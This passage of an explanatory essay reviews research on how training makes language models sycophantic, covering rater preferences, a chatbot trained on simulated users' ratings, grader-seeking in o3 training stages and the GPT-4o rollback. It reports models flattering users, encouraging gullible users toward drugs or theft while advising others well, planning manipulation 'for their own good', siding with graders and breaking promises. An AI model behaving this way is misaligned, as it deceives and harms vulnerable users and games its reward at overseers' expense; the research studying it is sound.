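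Raters may prefer sycophantic replies because they find them convincing rather than flattering. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a message containing a common misconception and two replies, one that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so they had no feelings of their own to protect, and some had probably just found the wrong answer convincing. A model trained on such choices would learn what persuades an average rater rather than what comforts a particular user.

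### Learning from users' own ratings

The evidence for tailoring is stronger when the reward comes from the users themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Users who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, while independent users rewarded good advice.

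Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still advising the others properly. Giving everyone the same reply would not have earned this reward, because the two groups rewarded opposite replies. The model could learn to distinguish the groups by other clues, without being told that someone was gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

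This tailoring may have been a learned habit, and the model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it was. When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It sometimes planned to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, and the model had not been trained with written reasoning.

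The researchers point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some did for Anthropic's early training data, their messages can reveal their tastes.

Real chatbots have since learned from users' ratings too. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term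 feedback.

The episode shows that users' ratings can matter outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o learned to treat susceptible users differently. A model that flattered everyone a little more could also have received better ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory, so even clear evidence of tailoring would not have shown that the ratings caused it.

### Siding with the grader

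The strongest evidence that training can produce approval-seeking comes from research on automated graders. Højmark and colleagues compared four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They taught copies of the model that different parties had opposite preferences, then observed whose preference each copy followed. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, EU law.

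Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other three, though on some tests the shift was small or uncertain. Results changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader, for example between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The test of broken promises showed the same trend. An early stage broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This difference was much larger at the late stage.

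In one example of its reasoning, the late model wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" To seek approval this way, a model has to predict a score, but it needs no information about the individual user. Even the "users" in these experiments were the worldwide community of people who program with chatbots, described as having one shared taste.

A chatbot that treated apologies the same way would need to identify upset users only if it expected its grader to prefer softer apologies for them.

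The method may be worse at detecting a model that tries to please users. To validate it, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing copies on all four tests, but on three of them it showed the user-pleasing copy siding slightly with the grader over users. The researchers attribute this mainly to incomplete training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

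These tests involved code, which a grader often checks by running it. A model trained on human preferences might reason about approval more in conversation than in coding, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

An automated grader can also reward comfort even if no human rater asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the ones for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

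The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, using a chat model to score replies according to these instructions. For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was more common when the instructions emphasised the value than when they emphasised its opposite, with averages of 39.9 and 36.9 per cent. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Scoring instructions like these reward agreement with users in general, so a model trained on them is more likely to learn a comforting manner than to adapt its replies to each user.

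### When sycophancy appears in training

The argument so far assumes that models learn to please people during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Between pretraining and preference training, a model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example replies. Nobody compares or scores the model's own replies at this stage.

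The researchers used three tests, and the table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies on two of them. The first measured how often a model took the user's side on questions of opinion. The second measured social sycophancy, including how often the model validated the user's feelings or avoided direct guidance.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
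|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

A third test counted how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. In all nine combinations of test and model, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

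On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50. The models scored above 70 after pretraining, so they already tended to side with the user before any training on approval. On the social test, validation rose sharply in all three models during SFT. A model that learns comforting replies by imitation doesn't need to predict whether anyone will approve of them. This favours conventional adaptation or stock phrasing over the strategic explanation, at least for how the behaviour began.

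Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy then increased. They concluded that earlier stages of training had probably also contributed.

Preference data still leans toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that could make its replies more or less sycophantic, and used it to score the training data. In all three model families, the replies that raters or other judges preferred scored higher on average than those they rejected. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT data. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo on the opinion test, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

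Raters may still have had an indirect influence. Many of the SFT examples came from larger chat models that had been through preference training. If raters' preferences had made those models more comforting, the smaller models could have learned this from the examples. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of the larger models do not publish their training data. The three models they studied are small, and preference training may matter more in other models.

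The results therefore weaken the claim that raters directly taught these models to be sycophantic, but they do not settle whether preference training taught the models to tailor comfort to the user. The social test measures how often a model is sycophantic, not which users it comforts. A model that comforts 75 per cent of users might comfort upset and calm users equally often, or it might comfort 90 per cent of upset users and 60 per cent of calm ones. Preference training could turn the first pattern into the second without changing the overall score. Researchers could test this by giving each released version of these models matched messages from upset and calm users, and checking whether the difference widens during pretraining, imitation or training on approval.
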